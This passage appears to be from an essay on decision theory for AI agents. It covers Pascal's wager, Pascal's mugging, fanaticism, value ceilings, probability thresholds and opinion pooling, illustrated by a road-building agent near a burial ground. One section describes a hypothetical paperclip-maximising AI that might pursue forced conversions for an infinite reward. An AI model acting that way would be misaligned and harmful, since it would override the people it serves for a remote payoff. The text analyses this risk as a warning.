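The expected-value rule does poorly by Worley's standard because it needs a list of hypotheses, a credence in each, a common scale and a figure for *L*. An AI that treated the villagers' refusal as a limit on where the road could go would need none of these. But it would still assume that living people can speak for whoever is buried there, and it would have no reason to leave the graves alone once the last villager had died.

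## Infinite rewards and very small probabilities

The calculation for the burial ground set no upper limit on *L*, the harm to the ancestors if they exist. Suppose the villagers say that an ancestor whose bones are moved loses her place among the dead forever. *L* is then infinite, and the value of the direct road, 6 − *pL*, is minus infinity at any credence above zero. The agent would have to take the detour even if it gave the ancestors one chance in a trillion trillion of existing and the detour used up the region's whole hospital budget.

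### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who died in 1662, used this kind of arithmetic to argue for belief in God. He did not try to prove that God exists. He thought reason could not settle the matter, and that everyone has to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the bet as a decision table, in which *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers:

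| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Bet against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Betting on God means believing, or at least taking steps towards belief. Pascal advised doubters to behave as believers do, by going to Mass for example, until belief came. If *p* is the credence that God exists, the expected values are

bet on God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞

bet against God: *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃ = a finite number

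The size of *p* makes no difference, so someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists gets the same answer as someone who is nearly sure. What a person gives up by believing makes no difference either, so the bet would be right even if it ruined their life.

A credence of exactly zero blocks the argument, because infinity times zero counts as zero here. But an agent that follows the regularity rule can't assign zero. Even a credence of one in a trillion trillion, which looked harmless when the question was only whether the agent had an open mind, now settles every decision. Some philosophers propose an infinitesimal credence instead, since an infinitesimal multiplied by infinity need not be infinite. Others say that a person with no evidence either way should have no credence at all, in which case she can't calculate an expected value and needs some other rule. One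 can also deny that heaven has infinite value, perhaps because a human could appreciate only a finite amount of it.

### Many gods

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that its table leaves out other possible gods. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. If one God gives eternal life to Catholics and another gives it to Muslims, both bets have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer either. It is also easy to invent gods, as one philosopher did with a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

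Infinities of opposite sign create a worse problem than ties. Suppose another tradition in the region holds that the dead remain trapped in the ground until someone digs them up, and then enter eternal bliss. The direct road now has some chance of an infinite harm and some chance of an infinite benefit. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the agent cannot evaluate the road.

Defenders of the wager reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, one should choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. Jeff Jordan suggested dismissing invented gods because no tradition supports them. James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that they also knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds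 of Protestantism and the pagan religions. An ecumenical reply holds that if several gods offer infinite rewards, believing in one of them must still be better than believing in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* gives two answers to this reply. The perverse master, who rewards nonbelief, is a counterexample, and an infinite reward might come from something unrelated to belief, such as a supreme pleasure machine.

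Schlesinger's rule does give the agent an answer again. The agent takes the detour, because the villagers' testimony makes it more probable that digging would harm their ancestors forever than that it would free them forever. But the rule sets no limit on how much the agent may give up for the detour. Even if the two probabilities differed by one part in a trillion trillion, that difference would outweigh every finite consideration, including the hospitals.

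### Why the wager may recommend nothing

Alan Hájek made a different objection in 2003, developing a point by Antony Duff. Suppose a woman tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so her plan has the same expected value as betting on God outright. The same is true if she bets on God only when her lottery ticket wins. Almost anything she does has some chance of ending in belief. If she goes out for a hamburger instead, she may still find God one day, and that small chance times infinity is infinite. So Pascal's premises do not show that betting on God is better than going out for the hamburger.

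Bradley Monton replied that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is back where she started. If tossing was reasonable before, it is still reasonable, and eventually the coin will land heads. Others then argued about plans in which each attempt gives her a smaller chance of betting on God than the last. If she rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and bets on God only if she rolls a 1, her chance of ever doing so is only one half.

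A simpler reply is that it is clearly rational to prefer a certainty of heaven to a coin toss for it, so any theory that ranks them equally is mistaken. Schlesinger's rule, which is to prefer the larger chance of an infinite reward, avoids this mistake.

In the burial ground example, if *L* is infinite, both routes have an expected value of minus infinity, because even the detour might run over an unmarked grave. Expected value therefore can't guide the agent's choice. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the route with the lower probability of infinite loss, it takes the detour. But by the same rule, it would also spend any amount on surveys to reduce the chance of hitting an unmarked grave from one in a million to one in two million.

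Rejecting Pascal's premises may not be enough to avoid the problem of infinite expected values. Someone who thinks they are almost certainly false, but gives them a tiny credence, still has to multiply that credence by infinity. Her own expected values are then infinite or undefined for everything she might do, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge".

### Pascal's mugging

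Some of this trouble remains when every number is finite, as in the story Bostrom (2009) tells in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the man has that much money.

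The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. He asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, minus the one he gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

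Pascal was safe as long as his trust in the mugger fell faster than the promises grew. His mistake may have been to name one probability for promises of every size, because the mugger could then choose the size. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that credence should fall in such cases because very few people can have power over the fates of a vast number of others, so a claim to have such power becomes less probable as the number increases. But Bostrom's mugger promises everything to Pascal himself, so Hanson's reason doesn't directly apply.

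Another reply adapts the many-gods objection. Perhaps some other stranger will reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. This reply works if the opposite possibilities are about equally probable, but the mugger answers that his word must count at least a little in favour of his own offer. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes about expected utility, and the two consider how far this would protect him next time.

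The villagers' case is not much like the mugger's. The number of graves limits how many ancestors could suffer, and the villagers complained about the road before anyone asked for a credence. At a credence of 2%, the harm to the ancestors is also about 200 trillion times as probable as the magical reward. Still, the agent uses the same rule in both cases, and changing the rule to give the desired answer in each is surprisingly hard.

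### A thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one for a hundred years with a slightly smaller chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginable number of years that has almost no chance of working, and dies that night.

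The same thing happens sooner if each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 1% of its current value:

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |

Each trade looks excellent. A person who has a 50% chance of living for a thousand years would surely accept a 49.5% chance of ten thousand. But 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.00004, so accepting 1,000 trades turns a guaranteed year of life into a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. After about 3,700 trades, the chance is as small as Pascal's credence in the mugger.

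Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure good, however large, and any chance, however tiny, there is some finite prize that makes the tiny chance better than the sure good.
- **Timidity:** at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, no matter how large.
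- **Intransitive preferences:** each ticket is better than the one before it, yet the last is not better than the first.

The trades can also involve suffering. A 99% chance of ten years of pain seems worse than one year of pain for certain. Anyone who makes the same judgment at every step must prefer a year of certain pain to a 0.004% chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years of it. This version is closer to the burial ground case, where the agent is trying to prevent a harm. Beckstead and Thomas think it is especially hard to be timid about suffering, because additional years of pain don't seem to become less bad as their number grows.

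### What each way out costs

A reckless agent gives the mugger its wallet once the promised reward is large enough. Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. If an agent prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite reward to any guaranteed finite reward, and an infinite reward is better still, then it must also prefer a tiny chance of the infinite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a splendid society but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value. The search keeps failing and they grow more certain that it is hopeless, but they never stop because they never become completely certain.

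A reckless agent might behave normally in ordinary life, since helping civilisation to survive and flourish is plausibly good for both finite and infinite prospects. But its reasons would be strange: it would avoid smoking mainly because a longer life improves the odds of seeing someone invent a way to live forever, and the pain of lung cancer would hardly count.

Reckless theories also face a more technical problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any prize it can give, and a player who had just won more than a trillion units should trade them for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless theory allows a gamble like this, unless it rejects the principle that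 one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

A timid agent has to refuse one of the devil's trades, and may also have to refuse much better ones. Imagine a machine with a 10% chance of activating and saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it 1,000 times. Each change makes it save ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where it activates, and one person fewer in the other 1%, which are the same cases each time. Every change is clearly an improvement. The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody, yet a timid theory can imply that it is no better than the original.

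An agent with intransitive preferences can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil can then sell it back the first ticket for a small fee and start again. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, accept that "better than" can be circular. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this view, but they say their paradox is a fair reason to become more confident in it.

### The case for fanaticism

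Philosophers often call recklessness fanaticism, and few have defended it. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) does so using a choice between two charities. A $2,000 gift to the first will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second researches whether exotic matter in the far future could support infinitely many blissful lives, and the same gift has a tiny chance of making this possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

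Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but gives reasons to distrust it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who overlook these differences are poor judges of a probability as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰.

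He then argues that denying fanaticism is worse. One of his arguments resembles the devil's trades, and another concerns ancient Egypt. If the value of a world has an upper limit, then how much good a person can do today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt. A donor choosing between two charities would therefore need to know about the ancient Egyptians, although nothing she does can affect them. In a related argument, a donor who knows little about ancient India may realise that she would rank the risky charity higher whatever she learned about India's past, and yet refuse to rank it higher now. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, the arguments about Egypt and India assume that a world with more total value is always better, so people who reject that assumption can resist them.

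Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the argument from India and a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. The second argument depends on separability, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when the same unrelated lives are added to both far away. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

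Let *W* be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let *X* and *Y* be gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each case, so 1, 3, 7 and so on. *W* is clearly better than either of them. By separability, two copies of *W*, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than *X* here and *Y* there. But the outcomes of *X* and *Y* can depend on one extra coin toss:

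- if it lands heads, *X* creates 1 life and *Y* creates twice as many as *W*, minus 1;
- if it lands tails, *X* and *Y* change places.

*X* and *Y* still have the right probabilities, but together they now always create exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*. Separability therefore implies that one pair of gambles is better than the other, even though the two pairs are equivalent.

Russell concludes that neither argument for fanaticism is persuasive. The general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions can support it. He says he does not know whether fanaticism is true, and that every consistent view is very strange. That seems a fair description of the debate, and it means AI builders have no safe theory to copy. They can still ask which proposed limits would stop the mugger without also dismissing the villagers.

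### A ceiling on value

One proposal is to give utility a ceiling, so that more of a good thing, or of a bad one, eventually makes almost no difference. For example, an agent could count a harm or benefit of *x* units as

1,000,000 × *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000)

This is nearly *x* when *x* is small and never reaches a million. The mugger's 10¹⁸ happy days now count as just under a million, so his offer is worth about a ten-billionth of a day. The result for the burial ground hardly changes, since an *L* of 1,000 counts as 999.

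Even with the ceiling, the claim that disturbed ancestors suffer forever can also determine the agent's choice. An infinite *L* counts as a million, so the detour is better at any credence above 0.0006%. The agent's credence matters again, which is an improvement, but it could easily be above that threshold. The result also depends on the ceiling, and a designer has no evidence for choosing a million over a trillion.

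The designer must also decide what counts towards the ceiling. If all the suffering in history counts and already totals 100 million units, the formula gives the ancestors' 1,000 units a weight of about 0.1. The ancestors would then lose their protection because other people had suffered long ago, which is Wilkinson's point about Egypt applied to harm. The agent can avoid this by applying the formula separately to the effects of each decision, but the same total harm then counts for less when one large project causes it than when many small ones do.

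A ceiling on value can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and further benefits add almost no value. So an action that helps a few people only if the past was horrible can be better than one that helps everyone only if it was good, even though the past was probably good.

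Designers who are unsure about ceilings cannot settle the matter by hedging. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an agent maximises expected utility over several moral theories, and favours whatever all of them favour, then its overall utility must be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities:

*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ

where every weight *α* is above zero. If even one of the theories has no ceiling, neither does the sum. An agent that gives 99% of its credence to a theory with a ceiling and 1% to a theory without one is therefore as open to the mugger as a convinced fanatic, provided he promises enough. A parliament of theories avoids this, because its seats depend only on credence.

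### Ignoring small probabilities

Another old proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and Monton has recently defended it. Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, a French naturalist, put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* notes that this kind of policy protects people from Pascal's mugging.

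Under Buffon's threshold, the villagers' claim still counts if the agent's credence in it is 2%, or even 0.1%, but not if it is 0.005%. At that credence, the expected harm would be 50 units if *L* were a million, but the threshold excludes it however high the stakes. Reasonable agents can differ so widely about silent ancestors that, under this rule, one might protect the ground while another ignored it completely.

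The threshold also doesn't stop large stakes from dominating when the probability is above it. If the agent's credence is 2% and *L* is infinite, the calculation gives the same result as Pascal's. A mugger with a slightly more believable story would also succeed.

Like the rule of acting on the most probable ontology, a threshold makes the choice depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.03% that the ancestors exist and would mind the road, split equally among five accounts of how they would suffer. Each account gets 0.006%, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores all five. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The five accounts then count together. But very close to the threshold, this version still prefers a chance of creating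 one happy life to a very slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives.

Small risks also add up. A builder who ignores a 0.005% chance of a fatal accident on each of 1,000 roads ignores a chance of nearly 5% that someone will die.

Petra Kosonen adds in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* that others can exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities. Suppose Buffon's follower has a 25% chance of receiving a ticket, and the ticket has a 0.02% chance of paying 100,000 units. His overall chance of the prize is 0.005%, which he treats as zero, so he pays a small fee to swap it for a 25% chance of 1 unit. If he wins the unit, a dealer offers to swap it for the original ticket. The ticket's 0.02% chance of winning is above his threshold and its expected value is 20 units, so he pays another fee to trade. He now has what he would have had without trading, minus two fees. If he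 hadn't won the unit, he would have nothing and would still have paid one fee. He could avoid this by planning ahead and refusing the first trade, but then he would be giving weight to a probability he claims to ignore.

### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney proposes a more permissive rule in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a lottery ticket with more winning numbers and the same prizes dominates one with fewer. Tarsney's rule forbids choosing a dominated option and permits any other choice.

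On its own, the burial ground case has no dominated option. At a credence of 2% and an *L* of 1,000, the direct road has a 98% chance of saving 6 units, and the detour is certain to avoid a loss of 994. Each option is more likely than the other to reach some level of value, so the agent may take the detour because of the villagers' claim but is not required to.

Tarsney then points out that an agent that cares about the world as a whole is always uncertain about how much good and bad there is elsewhere. Adding this uncertainty to both options spreads out their possible outcomes, which can make one option dominate the other. If the uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a simple curve with fairly long tails, a rough calculation suggests that a sacrifice with the higher expected value becomes compulsory once the spread of this background uncertainty exceeds the value given up divided by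 the probability that the sacrifice does good.

For the detour, the required spread is about 6 / 0.02 = 300 units. An agent that cares about a whole region could easily be that unsure how well the region is doing, so it would have to take the detour. For the mugger, the required spread is about 10 quadrillion happy days, or 27 trillion happy years. An agent that cares about one region is far less uncertain than that, so it may refuse to pay. Of the three limits, this one separates the villagers from the mugger most clearly. But an agent that cared about everyone who will ever live might well be uncertain by trillions of happy years, and the limit would protect it much less.

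### The maximiser that converts everyone

*Could an AI be Religious?*, a forum post, applies Pascal's reasoning to a familiar example from discussions of AI risk, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose the machine gives Catholicism a probability of 0.05% and thinks that, if Catholicism is true, God will reward it with infinite paperclips for converting the world. The physical universe can hold only finitely many paperclips, so trying to convert the world has the higher expected value. The post suggests that an AI told to maximise human wellbeing might try to baptise everyone for a similar reason.

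One commenter objected that religion is not special here, since a programmer can attach infinite utility to anything. The poster replied that the utility function in the example is ordinary and just counts paperclips. The infinity comes from the machine's predictions about the world, so its designers might not anticipate the problem. The commenter then argued that a religion is less probable than simpler stories with infinite rewards because it makes many detailed claims. The poster answered that any such story has an equally simple opposite, and that the existence of religions is at least weak evidence for one side.

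The poster is right about where the infinity comes from, and a designer who checked only the goal would find nothing religious in it. The particular prediction is much less convincing. By Hájek's argument, making paperclips in the usual way also has some chance of leading to the infinite reward, so the machine has no reason to prefer conversion unless it breaks ties by probability. If it does, it would look for the most probable source of infinite paperclips, which might be an undiscovered law of physics. There is no promise of paperclips in Catholic doctrine, and faith must be free under that doctrine, so forced conversions seem unlikely to earn the reward. The general worry remains, because a machine like this would devote itself to some remote possibility, and nobody could easily predict which one.

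Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would not necessarily stop the machine, since 0.05% is five times Buffon's limit. A ceiling on the value of paperclips would make the reward finite, but the machine might still try to convert people, depending on how close to the ceiling it could get by ordinary manufacturing.

*The effectiveness of religion*, another forum post, attempts the ranking that such a machine would need. It sets out to find the religion with the best expected afterlife and applies three filters:

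- how many people accept the authority behind the religion;
- whether that authority gives coherent conditions for the reward;
- whether people would experience the reward as pleasant.

The first filter favours the God of Abraham, whom about 55% of humanity worships. Christianity and Islam conflict over whether salvation requires or forbids believing that Jesus is God. Buddhism and Hinduism seem less exclusive, so a sincere Christian or Muslim might do well even if Buddhism or Hinduism is true. According to the post, the Qur'an and the Hindu scriptures give the most compelling accounts of good and bad afterlives. The post does not recommend any religion.

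The filters have serious weaknesses. Counting believers treats people who learned a religion from their parents as independent witnesses. Favouring the most attractive afterlife repeats Pascal's mistake with the mugger, because a tradition gains weight by promising more. The post does point out that, on a common reading of the Qur'an, God holds people fully accountable only after the message has reached them. If that is true, telling someone about Islam could expose them to a punishment they would otherwise have escaped, and a maximiser deciding whether to convert people would have to weigh this infinite risk against the infinite reward.

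### Which AI designs are exposed

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that maximises expected value is reckless if and only if it sets no upper limit on value. The vulnerable AI designs are therefore those that explicitly calculate expected value, can consider hypotheses with enormous stakes, and put no limit on how much an outcome can be worth.

For the most general agents of this type, the problem arises even without a mugger. De Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) that if an agent considers every computable hypothesis and its utility has no bound, then under certain assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because a short program can describe a gigantic number. In Solomonoff's prior, ten more bits cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a thousand, but they can multiply the number it describes by far more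 than that. The terms in the expected utility sum therefore keep growing, and the sum does not converge.

Ordinary software would fail for a more mundane reason, because the usual format for decimal numbers in computers holds nothing larger than about 10³⁰⁸. The devil's 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years would overflow to infinity. That value stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability the computer can represent, and subtracting one infinity from another returns an error value. A planning program comparing two such options could therefore choose at random, or by the order in which a programmer had listed them.

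Many learning systems already limit total reward. In reinforcement learning, designers often cap the reward for each step and discount later steps. If the reward is at most 1 per step and each step counts 99% as much as the one before it, the total can't exceed 100, however long or blissful the future is. This limits what the training rewards, but a system might still learn a goal that has no such limit.

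Language models are different because their developers train them to predict human writing and then to give answers that people, or other models following written principles, judge to be good. Their training data probably includes a good deal about Pascal's mugging. Most people would refuse to give the mugger their wallets, and most would think an assistant foolish if it handed over a user's money for a promise of magic. A model that has learned from such judgements has no utility function into which someone could insert 10¹⁸ happy days. For the same reason, it may be inconsistent and accept each of the devil's trades when asked about them one at a time, but reject the result.

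The danger returns if someone explicitly asks such a model to maximise expected value. The road agent might be a language model with sound judgement that writes a spreadsheet and follows the total. A single row for eternal harm, with a probability of 0.01%, would then decide the route. The officials could require the agent to stop and ask a person whenever one improbable row determines the result. That rule would also apply to the modest version of the villagers' claim, in which a 2% chance outweighs a certain saving, but the person asked could discuss the claim with the village.

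## Combining the probabilities of people who disagree

The calculation for the burial ground used a single number, *p*, for the credence that the ancestors exist and would mind the road. The people the agent serves would disagree about that number. Suppose the villagers put it at 90% and the officials at 1%. If the harm to the ancestors, *L*, is 1,000 units, the detour is better at any credence above 0.6%, so both groups' credences favor it. But if *L* is 20, the threshold rises to 30%, and the officials' credence would favor building through the graves while the villagers' would still favor the detour.

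### Whose credence could count

The agent's developer could set the probability. Developers already do this to some extent, since post-training shapes the beliefs expressed in a model's answers. If the developer published the probability, outsiders could at least hold it to that figure and check that its agent treats two villages alike. But the developer's staff have no special knowledge of the dead, and their figure would apply to burial grounds on every continent.

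Experts seem a better choice, as they are for landslides, but it is hard to say who the experts would be. Neuroscientists know how far minds depend on brains, which is relevant to whether people survive death. Anthropologists know what the villagers believe about their ancestors, but not whether those beliefs are true. Most philosophers of religion favour theism, while philosophers as a whole favour atheism. This may be because the specialists have studied the arguments more carefully, or because believers are more likely to take up the subject. People usually recognise experts by their record of correct answers, and nobody has such a record about ancestors who do nothing visible. The village elders might reply that they have dealt with these ancestors all their lives, but they have done so only if the ancestors exist.

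The user's credence is the natural choice if the agent works like a lawyer, who carries out a client's plans without judging the client's religion. A widow who asks an assistant to schedule prayers for her husband's soul doesn't need its opinion on whether souls exist. In the road case, though, the user is an official, and other people bear the harm if he is wrong, which is a reason to use the affected community's credence. But the detour also affects the taxpayers who pay for it and the patients who spend longer in an ambulance, and they may well agree with the official.

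Opinion pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one, would give all of them some say. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes epistemic justifications for a pooling rule, that the collective probability reflects the evidence well, from procedural ones, that it represents the members fairly. The case for giving experts a say is epistemic. The case for the affected community is mostly procedural, since having a grandmother buried does not make anyone's estimate of whether she survived death more accurate. Dietrich and List also ask whether members should adopt the collective probability as their own or only use it when acting for the group. The decision about the road requires only that they use it for the group, so villagers can keep their own beliefs about their ancestors even though the average is 0.455.

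### Averages and products

The simplest rule is linear pooling, a weighted average of the credences:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.455. Geometric pooling averages by multiplication instead. For a single yes-or-no claim, it turns each credence into odds, raises the odds to the power of that person's weight, and multiplies the results. The villagers' odds are 9 to 1 and the officials' are 1 to 99. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 9 × 1/99, or about 0.30, which is a credence of 0.23. A third rule, multiplicative pooling, multiplies the odds without taking the root. In its simplest form it assumes that everyone started from even odds.

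| Credences to pool | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 and 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

With *L* at 20 and the threshold at 30%, the linear average moves the road and the other two rules do not.

Geometric pooling gives a veto to anyone whose credence is zero. One official who is certain that the dead are gone brings the group's probability of spirits to zero, however many people disagree with him and however small his weight. A villager with a credence of 1 has the same power in the other direction, and if the group contains one of each, the rule gives no answer. Dietrich and List therefore apply it only to people who assign no possibility a probability of zero. A designer could replace each zero with a tiny number, but the result depends heavily on which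 number. Pooled with 0.9 at equal weights, one in a million gives 0.3%, and one in a trillion gives 0.0003%. An official can also lower the result a lot by reporting a smaller credence than he holds. Linear pooling limits this effect, because going from 0.01 to zero lowers the average by only half a percentage point.

The fault of linear pooling is that its result depends on whether the agent averages before or after updating on evidence. Suppose the agent learns of an event that is ten times as probable when the ancestors exist and would mind the road as when they don't exist or wouldn't mind it. Updating by Bayes' theorem raises the villagers' credence from 0.9 to 0.989 and the officials' from 0.01 to 0.092, for an average of 0.54. If the agent averages first and then updates the 0.455, it gets 0.89. Geometric pooling gives 0.75 in either order. Dietrich and List point out that when the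 order matters, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose the evidence. An elder who knew of the event could raise the result from 0.54 to 0.89 by mentioning it after the averaging.

On the other hand, geometric pooling depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the villagers split their 0.9 into 0.85 for ancestors who would grieve over the road and 0.05 for ancestors who would be angry, while the officials split their 0.01 into 0.001 for grief and 0.009 for anger. If the agent pools the three possibilities of grief, anger and neither, the probability of grief or anger is 0.14, down from 0.23, only because the question was divided more finely. Linear pooling gives 0.455 however the question is divided. When there are more than two possibilities, it is the only rule that always preserves unanimous opinions and makes the collective probability of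 each claim depend solely on people's probabilities for that claim.

This rigidity also prevents the agent from trusting different experts on different topics, though it would be sensible to trust neuroscientists on whether anyone survives death and elders on what the ancestors would mind. Suppose the neuroscientists give a probability of 0.02 that the ancestors exist, and the elders give 0.9 that the ancestors exist and would mind the road. If each group gets full weight on its own topic, the agent ends up with 0.9 for the claim that the ancestors exist and would mind, but only 0.02 for the claim that they exist, which is incoherent. Dietrich and List note that weighted averages generally require each person's weight to be the same on every topic. The agent can avoid the contradiction by asking the elders how probable it is that the ancestors would mind if they exist, and multiplying the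 answer by 0.02.

### What the disagreement rests on

Which rule is reasonable also depends on whether people have the same evidence. Mongin (2015) gives an example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks both how probable it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so each answers 10%. Averaging their answers gives 10%, but the observer can work out from those answers that both saw white, so the total is two and the correct probability is 100%.

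In the same way, if two isolated villages each had private evidence for their ancestors' existence, the pooled credence should be higher than either village's own. Multiplicative pooling has this effect, as the first row of the table shows. Using it within one village, where people heard the same stories from the same elders, would be a mistake because the agent would count those stories again with each new villager.

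If the villagers and the officials have told each other everything they know, private evidence cannot explain why they still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and their current credences are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. So if both sides reason as the theorem requires, they must have started from different priors. Pooling their probabilities then compromises between those priors, and no further evidence about silent ancestors could show that the compromise was a good one.

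The agent could keep the whole range from 0.01 to 0.9 instead of compromising on a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss such rules in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, and conclude that no single strategy suits every occasion. A range is enough when every probability in it leads to the same route, as with an *L* of 1,000. If *L* is 20, the threshold falls inside the range, and the agent needs another rule to choose.

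### Weighting by population

Giving the two groups equal weight is itself controversial. Suppose 300 villagers live in a region of 300,000 people, and everyone else shares the officials' credence of 1%. If the agent averages over people instead of groups, the pooled credence is 1.1%, so the villagers barely affect it.

Giving everyone's view equal weight can be defended as fair, since public decisions usually follow the principle of one person, one vote. But it is an odd way to estimate what exists. If a new housing estate doubled the region's population, the estimated probability that the ancestors' spirits exist would fall, although nobody had learned anything about them.

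Averaging by group is no more stable. With villagers and officials as two groups, the average is 45.5%. Adding the finance ministry as a third group lowers it to 31%, and adding the health ministry as a fourth lowers it to 23%, which is below the threshold for the detour. Whoever defines the groups can therefore decide whether the road takes the detour. Weighting people by how much they stand to lose would count the stakes twice, since the expected-value calculation already multiplies the credence by the stakes.

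An agent that tried to pool everyone's opinions would find that most people in the world have none on this matter. Surveys record whether Ghanaians or Swedes think ancestors can help or harm them, but someone in Stockholm has never considered the particular people buried in this ground. Pettigrew (2022) discusses groups whose members assign probabilities to different sets of propositions. He rejects four proposals for pooling their opinions and offers his own. People with different views of what exists are likely to form such groups, because an official may see no reason to assess the claim that "the ancestors are displeased".

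### Agreement for opposite reasons

Pooling credences solves only part of the agent's problem, because the villagers and officials also want different things. The agent can reject something that everybody wants if it averages their credences and their values separately, then chooses the option with the highest expected value based on those averages.

Suppose someone proposes building a museum at the burial ground. A villager thinks the museum would honour the ancestors if they are there, but would be an expensive sham if they are not. An official thinks it would be a fine use of the ground if the ancestors are not there, but an intrusion if they are.

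| | Credence that the ancestors are there | Value of the museum if they are | Value if they are not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Official | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of them expects to gain 0.8. But whether or not the ancestors are there, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 1, so the museum's average value to them is zero. If building it costs each of them 0.5, both still want it, but the averaging agent refuses to build it.

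Unequal weights do not help. Let *v* be the villager's share of the weight on values and *p* the pooled credence. The agent then values the museum, before costs, at

(2*v* − 1) × (2*p* − 1)

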